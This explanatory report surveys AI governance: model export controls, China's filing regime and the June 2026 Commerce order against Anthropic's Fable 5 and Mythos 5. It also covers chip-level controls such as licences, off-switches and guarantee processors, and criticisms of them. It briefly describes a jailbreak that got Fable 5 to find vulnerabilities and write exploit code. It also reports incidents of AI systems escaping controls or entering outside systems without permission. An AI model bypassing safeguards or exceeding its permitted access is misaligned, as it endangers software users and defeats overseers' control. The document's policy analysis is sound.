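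The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 extended US export controls to model weights, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), but the Trump administration chose not to enforce it. In May 2025 the Commerce Department said it would rescind the rule because it "would have stifled American innovation", according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

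A licensing law binds only developers within its reach. If a company abroad publishes its model's weights, a government can only regulate what people within its borders do with them. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that developers lose control once they publish, and that export controls can still work only at the right chokepoints. The most obvious chokepoints for a domestic rule are the companies that host models for others. A government could forbid them to offer unapproved models, and forbid other businesses to use such models.

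China already does something similar. A company must pass a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration, the country's internet regulator, before offering a generative AI service to the Chinese public. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that more than 700 large models had completed the filing by the end of 2025. Products must display their filing number, so customers and rivals can spot unregistered services. The regulator can fine, suspend or blacklist providers. China's rules partly aim to control content, but they show that a country can require approval before deployment and still have a busy AI industry.

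Such a rule works because a hosting company has to be visible to its customers. It must advertise, take payments and publish the names of its models, and an official can find out what it offers by opening an account. Serving many customers also takes a lot of hardware, which the company usually rents or keeps at a known address. If the regulator objects to a model, the company can delete it the same day, and has a strong reason to do so if it wants to stay in business.

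A private person who downloads the same model does none of these things. Once the file is on the computer, running it produces no invoice and needs no internet connection. The police would have to search the machine to find it, and they would have no particular reason to pick that one out of millions. Enforcing a rule on private use would require some control over what private machines run.

A business that uses an unapproved model internally falls between the two. Reflection's Beam runs on four chips, so a company could keep a copy in its own server room without outsiders noticing. But its staff would know, and one of them could report it. Its lawyers and insurers would probably object too. For these reasons, most large companies would obey a ban on use even if inspectors never came. A small company with a few trusted employees could ignore the ban more safely.

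A hosting ban therefore makes the model harder to use at scale, although the model still exists. Someone could still run one copy on their own computer, but renting a thousand chips to run a thousand copies would mean dealing with a cloud company, where regulators can enforce the ban. The ban helps most if the danger comes from many copies working together, and much less if a single copy is enough to help someone design a pathogen.

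A ban would also do more damage now than it would have earlier. If about 61% of usage among OpenRouter's top models goes to Chinese open-weight models, a government that refused to approve them would disrupt many ordinary businesses. Other governments may not do the same. Graylin and Rosenwasser note that Singapore's national model and the United Arab Emirates' K2-Think are both built on Qwen, the open model family from the Chinese company Alibaba.

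### Hosted models

A provider that keeps a model's weights on its own servers can control the model far more precisely. For example, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the American company's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the general public with its strongest safeguards to date. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went only to a small group of organisations that use it to find and fix weaknesses in software. A government could require such tiers by law, with stricter identity checks for tiers with fewer safeguards.

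The provider can also control individual requests. Anthropic runs smaller AI systems, called classifiers, alongside Fable 5 to detect and block dangerous questions or answers about cybersecurity. It set the classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that a user who finds a small gap still gets nothing of much value. Anthropic also keeps customers' data for 30 days to look for patterns of abuse. None of these measures works on a model that people have downloaded, because users can leave them out.

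Safeguards can also fail on a hosted model, because users can find jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting the model that get past them. Anthropic believes that no provider can currently prevent all jailbreaks and that somebody will probably find a universal one for its models, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous answers at once. It aims to make jailbreaks hard to find and to catch people who use them. A provider can respond to a new jailbreak by changing the classifiers for every user or by withdrawing the model, and Anthropic had to do both in June 2026.

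### The Commerce Department's letter of 12 June

Anthropic released the two models on Tuesday 9 June. At 5:21 pm on Friday, Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary, sent it a letter. Until further notice, Anthropic needed a licence to export or transfer either model "to any destination worldwide or to any ‘foreign person’ wherever located", according to the text quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). This included "deemed exports", the legal term for sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States. Lutnick did not explain why the restriction was necessary. He also threatened criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*.

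The Commerce Department uses non-public letters of this type, called "is-informed" letters, to tell a company that a particular export needs a licence. Just Security notes that the department has sent them fairly regularly to makers of chips and chipmaking equipment, usually about specific customers in China. No earlier letter had covered every foreigner.

The order applied immediately, and Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes Fable 5 as "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Graylin and Rosenwasser say that up to 70% of technical staff at leading American laboratories are foreign-born and conclude that the order locked out most of the engineers.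 That probably overstates the effect, since many people born abroad have become American citizens.

The cause was a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They used it to get the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the weakness. Anthropic replied that this was routine defensive work. In its own tests, less capable models from Anthropic, OpenAI and the Chinese company Moonshot found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could produce the same exploit.

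If those tests are right, the order did almost nothing to keep the capability from attackers, who could have used another model. But Anthropic had an interest in that result, and the government published no evidence of its own, so outsiders could not tell whether the order was a sensible precaution or a mistake.

Lawyers disputed whether the department had the power to issue it. When someone in Toronto sends a question to Fable 5, the weights stay on the server and only text crosses the border. Mayer Brown cites three opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the department said that remote use of software is not an export if the customer receives no source code or technology. Congress was also considering the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to grant authority over remote access, which suggests that the department did not already have that authority.

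The letter raised a second legal problem. The department had never treated an AI model, apart from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The law defines technology as the information needed to develop, produce or use another item, and Lutnick did not identify that item.

The department's position has some merit, because a foreign intelligence agency that can use Mythos 5 gets much of the benefit of owning it, at least until Anthropic closes the account. Lutnick relied partly on a rule that lets the department require a licence when an export might help military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, and Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave him a factual basis for concern. But the firm found no precedent for using that concern to restrict every foreigner, whatever their country or purpose. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued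 to overturn the order, arguing among other things that it exceeded the department's powers.

The department reopened access in stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign staff, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 stayed under the order. Mythos 5 came back first, despite having fewer safeguards, because it had few enough users for officials to approve them by name. On the same day OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of vetted partners, at the government's request. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had nothing against extensive testing but added, "I just don’t like the idea of the government picking the customers".

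On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls altogether. In his letter, quoted in The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*, he wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity. Anthropic had also trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon researchers' method in more than 99% of cases, though it interferes more often with ordinary programming. Customers regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

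Lutnick sent one letter, and within hours one of the world's most capable models was unavailable to almost everyone. No hardware restriction could have worked so quickly, and a ban on chip sales would have left the model running. The letter took effect this fast because Anthropic held the weights, operated in the United States and had to obey American law.

The order was also much broader in practice than on paper, because Anthropic could not tell foreigners from Americans. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI companies and their customers to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. With such controls, a future order could let Americans keep their access. But checking nationality properly would require asking hundreds of millions of people for a passport or something like it, and trusting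 employers to vouch for their staff.

The government had no such power over a published model. On 13 June, the day after Lutnick's letter, the Chinese laboratory Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under a licence that lets anyone download and run it, and advertised access without borders. A day later the city government of Rio de Janeiro published an open model built on Qwen. Graylin and Rosenwasser describe these releases as responses to the order. The order may have influenced their timing and advertising, but training a large model takes longer than a day, so Z.ai must have built GLM-5.2 before the letter arrived.

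Open models have generally been less capable than the best closed ones, but GLM-5.2 shows the limits of restricting access even if it did not match Mythos 5. Z.ai is outside American jurisdiction, and even if the Chinese government had ordered it to withdraw the model, anyone who had already downloaded the weights could have kept using them.

### Powers to block a model

Lutnick used export law because the United States had no law designed for the purpose. An executive order of 2 June had let companies voluntarily show new models to the government before release, but it gave officials no power to stop a release. Just Security concluded that, without broader safety rules, the department might be able to act only through private orders to individual companies. Anthropic itself said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a legal process that is "transparent, fair,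 clear, and grounded in technical facts".

Anthropic has since offered Congress a draft bill that would let the government block a model posing an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an AI that had escaped human control. Developers would also have to test their models, publish the findings and give independent evaluators access.

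On Anthropic's account of the June jailbreak, this standard would not have justified switching off Fable 5, since the model revealed nothing that other models could not. The standard would also protect companies from orders based on vague suspicion. Its weak point is the word "imminent". Evaluators can test before release whether a model knows how to make a pathogen, but they can seldom show that someone is about to use it to make one. Showing that an AI is about to escape control is harder still, and by the time the evidence is clear, a block may come too late.

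Three senators, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, have been negotiating a separate bill. *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026) describes the terms as they stood in September. Developers of the most advanced models would have a legal duty to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophe. The government could block a model it judged unsafe. The company could challenge the decision in federal court, which would produce the public reasoning that was missing in June. The bill would also override state AI laws. The negotiators had not published a text and were still discussing how much power the government should have.

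Both proposals focus on release, which is the right time to prevent misuse by customers but too late to prevent dangers that arise during testing. Sanders's office justified his bill partly by citing recent incidents in which AI systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta escaped controls or entered outside systems without permission. MeriTalk reports that some of the OpenAI models were still being tested. To prevent such incidents, a government would need authority over what developers run in their own data centres and a way to find out what they are running.

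## The case for chips that run only approved programs

Some researchers think that developers' own chips could do much of this checking. In their view, a government does not have to choose between restricting hardware and restricting software, because hardware can enforce rules about software. If chips ran only approved programs, a government could target dangerous software by regulating a product that very few companies can make.

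Games consoles already work roughly like this, normally starting only games that carry the manufacturer's digital signature. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) want to apply the idea to AI worldwide. Their "Compute Pause Button" would combine several hardware mechanisms with chip registries and export controls, so that a dangerous training run would be technically infeasible as well as illegal. They concede that some of the hardware is not ready to deploy.

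The idea also has a supporter in Congress. Bill Foster, a Democrat from Illinois, plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). Each chip would have to verify its licence before connecting. Foster also co-sponsors the Chip Security Act, which could make it possible to detect that a chip had ended up in the wrong country, but not to switch it off.

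Several of the proposed mechanisms limit how long a chip works, or how many chips work together, without examining programs. They leave people to decide who gets permission.

### Licences and off-switches

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, gives a detailed design for a chip that needs a licence to keep working. It has five steps:

1. The chip generates a long random number, called a nonce.
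2. The chip's owner sends the nonce to an authority, such as a regulator or a group of governments.
3. If the authority approves, it signs the nonce with a secret key. The signed nonce is the licence.
4. The chip checks the signature against a public key built into its circuits.
5. If the signature is valid, the chip adds a set amount to its usage allowance. Each operation uses up one unit, and at zero the chip stops.

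The public key can only check signatures, not make them, so a thief who takes the chip apart and reads the key still cannot issue licences. The nonce stops the owner from reusing an old licence. A million chips that each used 2,000 nonces a day for five years would use about 3.7 × 10¹² in total, and a new 128-bit nonce would have about a one in 10²⁶ chance of matching any of them.

The licence has to expire because the owner controls what reaches the chip and could block a command to switch off. Blocking messages does not help an owner who needs a new licence to keep using the chip. The allowance also returns to zero whenever the chip loses power, so a chip that a thief unplugs and steals will not work until the authority approves it again.

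A gentler version would slow the chip down. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a proposal from RAND, an American research organisation, in which a chip with an expired licence drops to 1% of its normal performance. At that speed, sixteen H100s would need about five years for a training run of 10²² FLOP that normally takes them 18 days. Intel On Demand, which lets customers pay to unlock features of processors they already have, is a commercial precedent.

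A single licence check would give an attacker only one thing to defeat, so Petrie would put thousands of small "security blocks" in each chip. Each block has its own nonce and allowance, and controls a minor but essential job such as adding numbers or routing data. If many blocks stop, the chip's results are useless. An attacker, who normally needs only one success, would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them.

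Petrie estimates that a block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would use fewer than 400 million, less than 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. Ansari thinks this budget looks tight once designers add protection against attackers who measure or disturb the circuits. Even if each block needed ten times as many transistors, the total would be about 5% of the chip's transistors, which a government that feared catastrophe might well accept.

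All of this only meters the chip's use. The blocks treat a weather simulation and a forbidden training run alike, so a licensed owner can use the allowance for either. Petrie suggests that later versions could issue licences for particular model weights or approved workloads (the jobs a computer runs). For example, the authority could sign a fingerprint of an approved weights file, a short number calculated from the whole file that changes if any part of it does. The chip would recalculate the fingerprint to check that it matches before running the model. Approving only the inference program would not be enough, since the same program can run a harmless model or a dangerous one.

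Petrie leaves this extension to future work, and it would be a large addition, because a block that controls one small circuit cannot detect which model the whole chip is running. The chip would also only check whether a model had been approved, so people would still have to test the model and decide whether to sign it. Anyone who adapted a signed model, even with half an hour of extra training on school mathematics, would need a new signature for the resulting file.

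### Limiting which chips can work together

A fixed set is a group of chips that can exchange data with one another at full speed but with all other chips only slowly. Ansari reports one proposal to hold traffic with chips outside the group below 1 gigabyte per second. This would limit the size of a training run because chips that train a model together have to keep combining their changes to the weights. For a model with 70 billion parameters, one set of changes at 16 bits takes up 140 gigabytes and would take more than two minutes to cross a single link at 1 gigabyte per second. It would take about a sixth of a second over NVLink, the fast connection between H100s in a server, which can carry 900 gigabytes per second.

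Limiting H100s to fixed sets of 16 would enforce the MIRI draft treaty's cluster limit through hardware. Owners could buy as many sets as they liked but could not easily join them into one large machine. The chips would not need to detect AI programs or send reports, and they could run without a licence.

But a fixed set restricts training a model much more than running one. Reflection's Beam runs on four chips, so a set of 16 could run several copies. Fixed sets also rely on training requiring chips to exchange large amounts of data. Newer training methods require far less, so Al Ramiah and colleagues doubt the long-term value of fixed sets, even though they include them in their plan.

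### A second processor that checks the work

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a device that examines what the chip is doing. Its main parts are a secure enclosure and a "guarantee processor".

The enclosure surrounds the AI chip, its memory and the guarantee processor. If someone tries to open it, the device erases its secret keys. It can also blow many microscopic fuses, which permanently disables the AI chip. This mechanism is separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

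The guarantee processor sits between the AI chip and the rest of the world. It has access to the data and instructions passing in either direction and to some of the activity inside the chip. It compares this activity with a set of rules and can block an operation that would break them. The parties in charge can change the rules through updates. A chip whose owner did not install an update for, say, three months would stop working.

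Suppose the rule is the MIRI draft's ban on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Each guarantee processor counts the computation that went into every intermediate result. When one chip passes a result to another, its guarantee processor attaches a signed receipt with the count, and the next processor adds the new work to the total. On 10,000 H100s, the total would reach the limit after an average of 10²⁰ FLOP per chip, or about three days, and the processors would then block the next step. An owner could not evade the limit by alternating the training run with other work, such as weather simulations.

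Receipts can also help an owner prove that its chips were not used for a hidden training run. To prove this, a month's receipts must account for all the computing the chips could have done, including the time they were idle, and show that none of it was AI. The processors can combine thousands of receipts into one signed statement, such as that a model took less than 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so the owner does not have to reveal the details. This matters between rivals like the United States and China, neither of which wants the other's inspectors to read its code.

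Besides limiting FLOP, the rules could restrict the training data or method, or require a model to pass automated tests before its training continued. The guarantee processor would not have to be very powerful to check the AI chip's arithmetic by repeating a sample of it. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) suggests a processor with about 1/192 of the computing power of an NVIDIA Blackwell chip.

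Petrie and colleagues also describe "controlled deployment", which would give developers some of the control over distributed copies of a model that they now have only over models they host. The developer encrypts the weights so that only approved devices can decrypt them, and those devices run the model only with its safeguards in place. A hospital or a foreign government could then run a powerful model privately on its own premises, without being able to copy it or remove the safeguards. This could make a strict rule easier to accept, because people would get access to models that developers might otherwise refuse to hand over. It would not restrict weights that are already public and run on ordinary chips.

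The original idea, from co-author David "davidad" Dalrymple, was a device that would enforce an agreed set of rules by itself, so that no authority had to know where it was or who owned it. Petrie and colleagues now think this is probably infeasible, at least at first. Nobody can yet define many safety properties precisely enough for a chip to check, and a chip cannot determine whether a user looking for software vulnerabilities means to repair or exploit them. The devices would therefore have to send some information to people outside, and early versions would probably need occasional inspections too.

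### Hardware that demands a proof

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes requiring every program to come with a mathematical proof that it obeys certain rules. The method builds on proof-carrying code, which the computer scientist George Necula proposed in the 1990s. People write a formal specification of what the program must or must not do. An AI then writes the program and a proof that it meets the specification. The hardware checks the proof and runs the program only if the proof is valid.

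The AI that wrote the proof doesn't have to be trustworthy, because even a superintelligence cannot produce a valid proof of something false. Checking a proof is also much easier than finding one. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a checker for a mathematical proof system written in only 300 lines of code.

They argue that this is the only path to controllable AGI. A computer has a finite number of states, so if no proof exists that it is safe, there must be some way to make it unsafe, and a malicious superintelligence may find it. This logic is sound for a precisely defined machine, but the shortest proof may be too long for anyone to find, and failing to find one does not show that the machine is dangerous. A proof also covers only what the specification describes. It is fairly easy to specify that nobody can log in without a valid password, but nobody knows how to write "do not drive humanity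 extinct" as a formula about a program's output.

Tegmark and Omohundro accept that current neural networks are too messy for this kind of proof. They hope other AI systems will extract what a network has learned and rewrite it as conventional code, and they admit that some components their plan needs did not exist in 2023. If governments required proof-checking hardware before that work succeeded, they would effectively ban nearly all present AI, because the hardware would reject Llama 3, Beam and every similar model, safe or not.

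### How close these mechanisms are

Ansari sorted 20 mechanisms for governing AI hardware into four groups, by whether they can be deployed now, need a few years of engineering, need research and development, or are speculative. Ansari based the ratings on published work and took the more cautious view where sources disagreed. The ratings do not cover secret projects, and Ansari did not test the designs.

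| Mechanism | What the chip checks | Does it judge the program? | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiring licences and off-switches | A signature and an allowance | No, it meters the chip | Needs research and development; simpler licences near-term |
| Fixed sets | Which chips it exchanges data with | No, it limits the cluster | Speculative |
| Licences for particular weights or workloads | A match with something already approved | No, people judge it beforehand | Not rated separately |
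| Flexible guarantees | Training FLOP, data and other technical properties | Yes, but not the user's purpose | Needs research and development |
| Proof-checking hardware | A proof that the program meets a specification | Yes, against that specification | Not among the 20 |

The mechanisms that Ansari considers deployable now include export controls, physical inspections, power monitoring and the records that cloud companies already keep. None of them makes a chip reject a program. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some variant of flexible guarantees is feasible, though they expect early versions to be less secure and to support only simpler rules. A prototype that measures a chip's power use already exists, but checking every training run in a large data centre would require much more.

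### NVIDIA's mining limiter

NVIDIA has already sold chips that slowed down when they detected a particular kind of program. In February 2021, during a shortage of graphics cards, it announced that the GeForce RTX 3060, a card for video games, would mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum at about half speed. Mining was a repetitive calculation that earned people new Ethereum, and miners were buying cards that NVIDIA wanted gamers to have. A limiter checked for signs of this calculation and slowed the card when it found them, but games still ran at full speed.

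The first version of NVIDIA's mining limiter failed within about a month. NVIDIA put a stronger version on more cards from May 2021, but miners had recovered part of the lost speed by August and all of it by May 2022. That September, Ethereum switched to a system that needs no mining, and NVIDIA soon dropped the limiter.

The failure of NVIDIA's limiter is a bad sign for any control that tries to recognise a program by its behaviour. The limiter had to detect only one well-known calculation, while AI training takes many forms that change every year. NVIDIA designed the cards and had a commercial reason to make the limiter work, yet the limiter kept attackers out for only a few months at a time. Once someone had defeated it, everyone else could download the workaround.

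The limiter was a weak test of licences and off-switches, though. A licensed chip stops unless it gets a signature, so it does not have to recognise anything. The people who beat the limiter had the cards at home, could try as often as they liked, made money as soon as they succeeded and faced no inspectors. Petrie's off-switch is also meant to make an attacker repeat difficult physical work on every chip. But a logical mistake in the design of the blocks would remove that advantage, because an attack that exploited it could spread as easily as the mining software did.

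### Chips already in use

Manufacturers cannot add new circuits to chips that people already own. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding a mechanism like flexible guarantees to all the leading chip designs would take one to four years, and that it would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years before older chips were no longer useful for the most advanced AI. If manufacturers started in January 2027, the whole process would take 3.7 to 7.9 years and end between autumn 2030 and late 2034. Ansari cites a similar estimate of 18 months to four years for development, followed by four more years for the chips to become widespread enough.

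Even then the old chips would not disappear. Ten thousand H100s can complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in three days today, and they will still be able to do so in 2034 if they still work. Waiting for newer chips to outclass them is therefore enough only if the danger comes from the most advanced models.

Governments could restrict existing chips in the meantime. Petrie and Aarne suggest that a change to the firmware, the low-level code built into a device, could make these chips require regular licences. The manufacturer would have to help, because many chips accept only firmware that it has signed. Another option is to replace a server's network card with one that acts as a guarantee processor. Data from many chips passes through this card, and cloud companies already replace it with their own designs. Inspectors could also use seals and cameras to detect tampering.

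All these measures need access to the chip or a cooperative owner. A government can order a cloud company to install new firmware and check that it has done so, but a smuggler will ignore the order. At large sites with known addresses, guards and inspectors can make up for much of what the old hardware lacks, which is one reason the MIRI draft would require every large cluster to be moved to a monitored site. NVIDIA has also begun to promise more checks after a sale. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the company will visit customers' sites after delivery to make sure the chips are still where they should be.

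The delay is a reason to start early if these chips are to be useful at all. Petrie and colleagues concede that the technology may arrive too late or prove unnecessary, but they think it is likely enough to be valuable that governments should fund the research now. Ansari adds that governments' power to require these mechanisms depends on chipmaking staying as concentrated as it is now, and that they could lose that power during a delay.

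### Stolen keys and tampering

Whoever steals the authority's secret key can unlock any chip that accepts it. Petrie proposes splitting the power to sign among several independent parties and keeping their keys in protected hardware. Different batches of chips would also use different keys, so one theft would unlock only part of the supply. These measures would help a great deal, but Petrie's design wires the public key into the circuit to stop anyone from changing it. The authority therefore could not replace the key after a theft, and the affected chips might stay unlocked permanently.

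Losing the keys would be almost as bad, since every chip would stop when its allowance ran out. Petrie recommends keeping backups in several countries, although each backup is another place the keys could be stolen from. A broken network connection would be a smaller problem, because licences could last for days and the owner could carry nonces and licences by hand.

Tampering is harder to rule out, especially when a government owns the chip. According to Ansari, companies trying to avoid a fee will mostly look for software flaws, which current security methods can address. Well-funded criminal or terrorist groups may also attack the hardware. States have laboratories that can take chips apart and alter their circuits, but Ansari considers it implausible that even a state could do this to thousands of chips one at a time. A state would do better to corrupt the design or the factory, so that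 every chip had the same hidden weakness. Petrie proposes that auditors cut open and photograph a random sample of finished chips to look for changes.

Strong enclosures exist for smaller devices. Petrie and Aarne found four products from IBM and a company called Private Machines that have the highest rating under an American standard for cryptographic hardware. Nobody has publicly broken them, though someone broke an older IBM device. An enclosure for AI chips would have to be larger and let out far more heat, since a single H100 can draw about 700 watts.

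Ansari argues that the protection can be imperfect as long as defeating it costs companies and criminals more than complying, and an attack by a state leaves traces. Nuclear inspectors similarly rely on seals that reveal tampering. That standard is sensible for a treaty whose inspectors can visit, but it works less well for a small number of chips. Petrie's main aim is to prevent the unauthorised use of 10,000 or more chips, yet a state that secretly unlocked 100 H100s would already have six times what the MIRI draft allows outside monitored sites.

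### A foreign off-switch

Few governments would want their hospitals, banks and armies to depend on chips that another country can disable, even if they trusted the engineering. Ansari rates remote disabling as speculative on political grounds alone. The United States would gain the most power from it, because it is home to the main chip designers, and the buyers with the most reason to fear that power include the very countries an AI treaty would need. (Users who simply want control of their own computers have objections of their own.)

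Petrie and colleagues suggest several ways to share or limit this power. A licence could require signatures from several governments. If all of them had to sign, none could approve a dangerous project alone, but each could block everyone else's chips. Alternatively, a signature from any one government could be enough, which would prevent such blocking but let each government license whatever it wanted. A majority rule would fall between the two, although a country that expected to be outvoted would still object.

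Chips could also have a minimum set of permitted uses that no authority could withdraw. A chip without a current licence might still work in a small cluster, or run popular models and simulations that the authorities had signed as safe. Petrie and colleagues compare this to a bill of rights. But permanent permission is hard to take back if someone discovers years later that a model on the list is dangerous.

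Petrie and colleagues also describe devices with no off-switch, which only produce signed evidence of what their owners have done and leave any response to diplomacy or the courts. The makers would publish the design and let rival states check it for hidden functions. A device could also use three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and act only when at least two agree. Devices that only produce evidence would be easier for a proud or suspicious government to accept, but they could not stop a training run that the government had decided to complete.

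A state that can manufacture chips could leave any of these arrangements by making ordinary ones. Petrie and colleagues used a simple game-theory model to work out when such a state would prefer to stay. The agreement holds if a state that breaks it has at most a 75% chance of winning the race that follows, if everyone thinks an uncoordinated race carries at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, and if winning is worth no more than about 1.5 times as much as the existing balance of power. At those limits, if defeat and catastrophe both count as zero, breaking the agreement is worth 0.75 × 0.9 × 1.5, or about 1.01, compared with 1 for keeping it. No matter what the chips could verify, a government that valued victory at three times the existing balance would want to leave at those odds.

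## The case against restricting either

People who want to control their own computers will object to a licensed chip, whichever government controls it. Other critics distrust the officials who would grant the licences, or think that restrictions would harm research and security more than they would improve safety. In the United States, some constitutional law also supports critics of software rules. Few of these critics reject every possible rule, and several would accept one kind of restriction to avoid the other.

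### A computer that runs every program but one

The best-known objection comes from Cory Doctorow's *The Coming War on General Computation*, a 2011 talk at a hackers' conference in Berlin, years before large language models existed. Doctorow argued that a computer is more like a wheel than a car, since the same machine runs a spreadsheet, a game or a program that copies films. Nobody asks for a wheel that works for everyone except bank robbers, because a wheel is too simple and general for that. In his view, lawmakers misunderstand this and treat each program as a removable feature, like a hands-free phone in a car, which they can ban because a car without one is still a car.

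In his view, nobody knows how to build a computer that runs every program except a forbidden one. The closest substitute is an ordinary computer with spyware, a program that watches what the owner does, steps in when it detects something forbidden, and resists removal. For example, six million Sony music CDs secretly installed software that stopped people from copying the songs and hid itself from the computer's owner.

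Doctorow (2012), in *The Coming Civil War over General Purpose Computing*, added that such controls make computers less secure. Owners who can't see or stop a program on their own machine also can't see or stop a criminal who takes it over. Governments that rely on the controls are tempted to ban people from publishing their flaws. The controls fail anyway, because once one expert breaks them, everyone else downloads the result. Doctorow admits that some programs will frighten even him, but he expects bans on them to fail in the same way.

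This description fits some proposals for AI chips. The guarantee processor that Petrie and colleagues propose would monitor the chip's work and override its owner, though they would publish its design. An expiring licence also overrides the owner, but it doesn't monitor what the chip runs. Doctorow's objection to overriding owners still applies to such a licence, but his claim that nobody can build a machine that excludes one program does not.

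He also does not object to security hardware as such. In a 2012 talk, he distinguished "lockdown", in which a chip accepts only software signed by parties chosen by someone other than the owner, from "certainty", in which the owner chooses whom to trust and the chip accurately reports what is running. A chip that produced signed evidence for a treaty inspector but could not stop anything from running would fall between the two.

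The failure of copy protection is weaker evidence against limits on training than against limits on use. A film company loses control as soon as one person makes an unprotected copy, whereas a government that limits training loses control only when somebody unlocks thousands of chips. But a ban on running a downloaded model has the same weakness as copy protection, because one unlocked computer is enough to evade it.

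### Data centres and home computers

Supporters of chip rules usually reply that they don't want to regulate people's laptops. Sastry and colleagues want to exempt consumer hardware, and the MIRI draft treaty does not cover clusters with less capacity than 16 H100s. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* makes this kind of reply to critics who had called Plan A an "Orwellian dystopia". Plan A is a proposal for the United States and China to track all AI chips so that neither has to trust the other.

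Doctorow's exceptions give the reply some support. He accepts that aircraft and nuclear reactors may be special cases because their operators already face surprise inspections and heavy reporting, so government control over their software might not spread to other parts of life. A site with 10,000 AI chips is far more like a reactor than a laptop in this respect. Its owner is also a company, which has a weaker claim to privacy than someone with a hearing aid or a home computer.

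Many readers of the post were unconvinced. One commenter on Astral Codex Ten feared that chip rules would threaten powerful home workstations built from old server parts, since expensive chips become cheap over time. This reader would accept the rules only if they never restricted anything that could run from a normal 120-volt outlet. Another predicted that manufacturers would design chips to fall just below any legal limit, that people would train AI on them, and that officials would respond by widening the rule until it covered nearly every computer.

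A common American household circuit supplies at most 1,800 watts, enough for two H100s at 700 watts each and the rest of the machine. The MIRI limit therefore does not affect someone running such a machine at home today. But if computing per watt doubled three times, the same outlet could power the equivalent of 16 H100s, and the user would need to move the machine to a monitored site. Better training methods would also give regulators a reason to lower the limit.

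Plan A seems to anticipate this. According to a passage that one commenter quotes, it would consider further measures if consumer hardware production looked likely to reach about twice its current level. Governments could then cap and trade consumer chips, redesign them so that they can't be used to train AI, or do both. Other readers pointed out that graphics and AI both rely on linear algebra, so a redesigned chip would either be slow at some ordinary tasks or need to monitor what its owner was doing. Some defended the plan by arguing that a chip can be good enough for games and still far too slow for frontier training, which is true of current gaming cards.

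The promise to leave home computers alone is credible for now, but nobody can make it permanent. If dangerous training ever fits on a home machine, a government will have to either regulate that machine or give up on preventing the training. How soon that might happen depends on how much hardware dangerous AI needs. Someone who expects it to keep needing thousands of chips can support a data-centre rule without accepting broader restrictions.

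### Who grants the licences

Whoever issues licences for chips or models decides who may build AI. A licensing office could favour companies it already knows, which can afford to hire lawyers and former officials, or punish a company that had criticised the president. From the New World's *Hardware is Centralized, Software is Decentralized* argues that a licensing agency would invite double standards that help established companies and hurt start-ups. The article favours a limit on total FLOP, which can apply equally to every company.

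A fixed limit leaves officials less to decide. Under the MIRI draft, nobody may train above 10²⁴ FLOP, so OpenAI could not lobby for an exemption that a start-up would be refused. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, however, a developer needs approval, so officials would still have discretion. Universities and small companies would do much of their work in that range.

Events in 2026 have made this worry more concrete. The Commerce Department's June letter to Anthropic gave no reasons. SAN's *The US has classified code as weapons before* (2026) reports that officials then approved GPT-5.6's early customers one at a time. Sixteen months earlier, Vice President JD Vance had told European leaders that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry. Zvi's *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins* describes a White House order that stopped Anthropic from expanding access to Mythos. Zvi thought requiring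 permission for releases could be right if the government did it well, but that officials had avoided preparing to do it in an orderly way.

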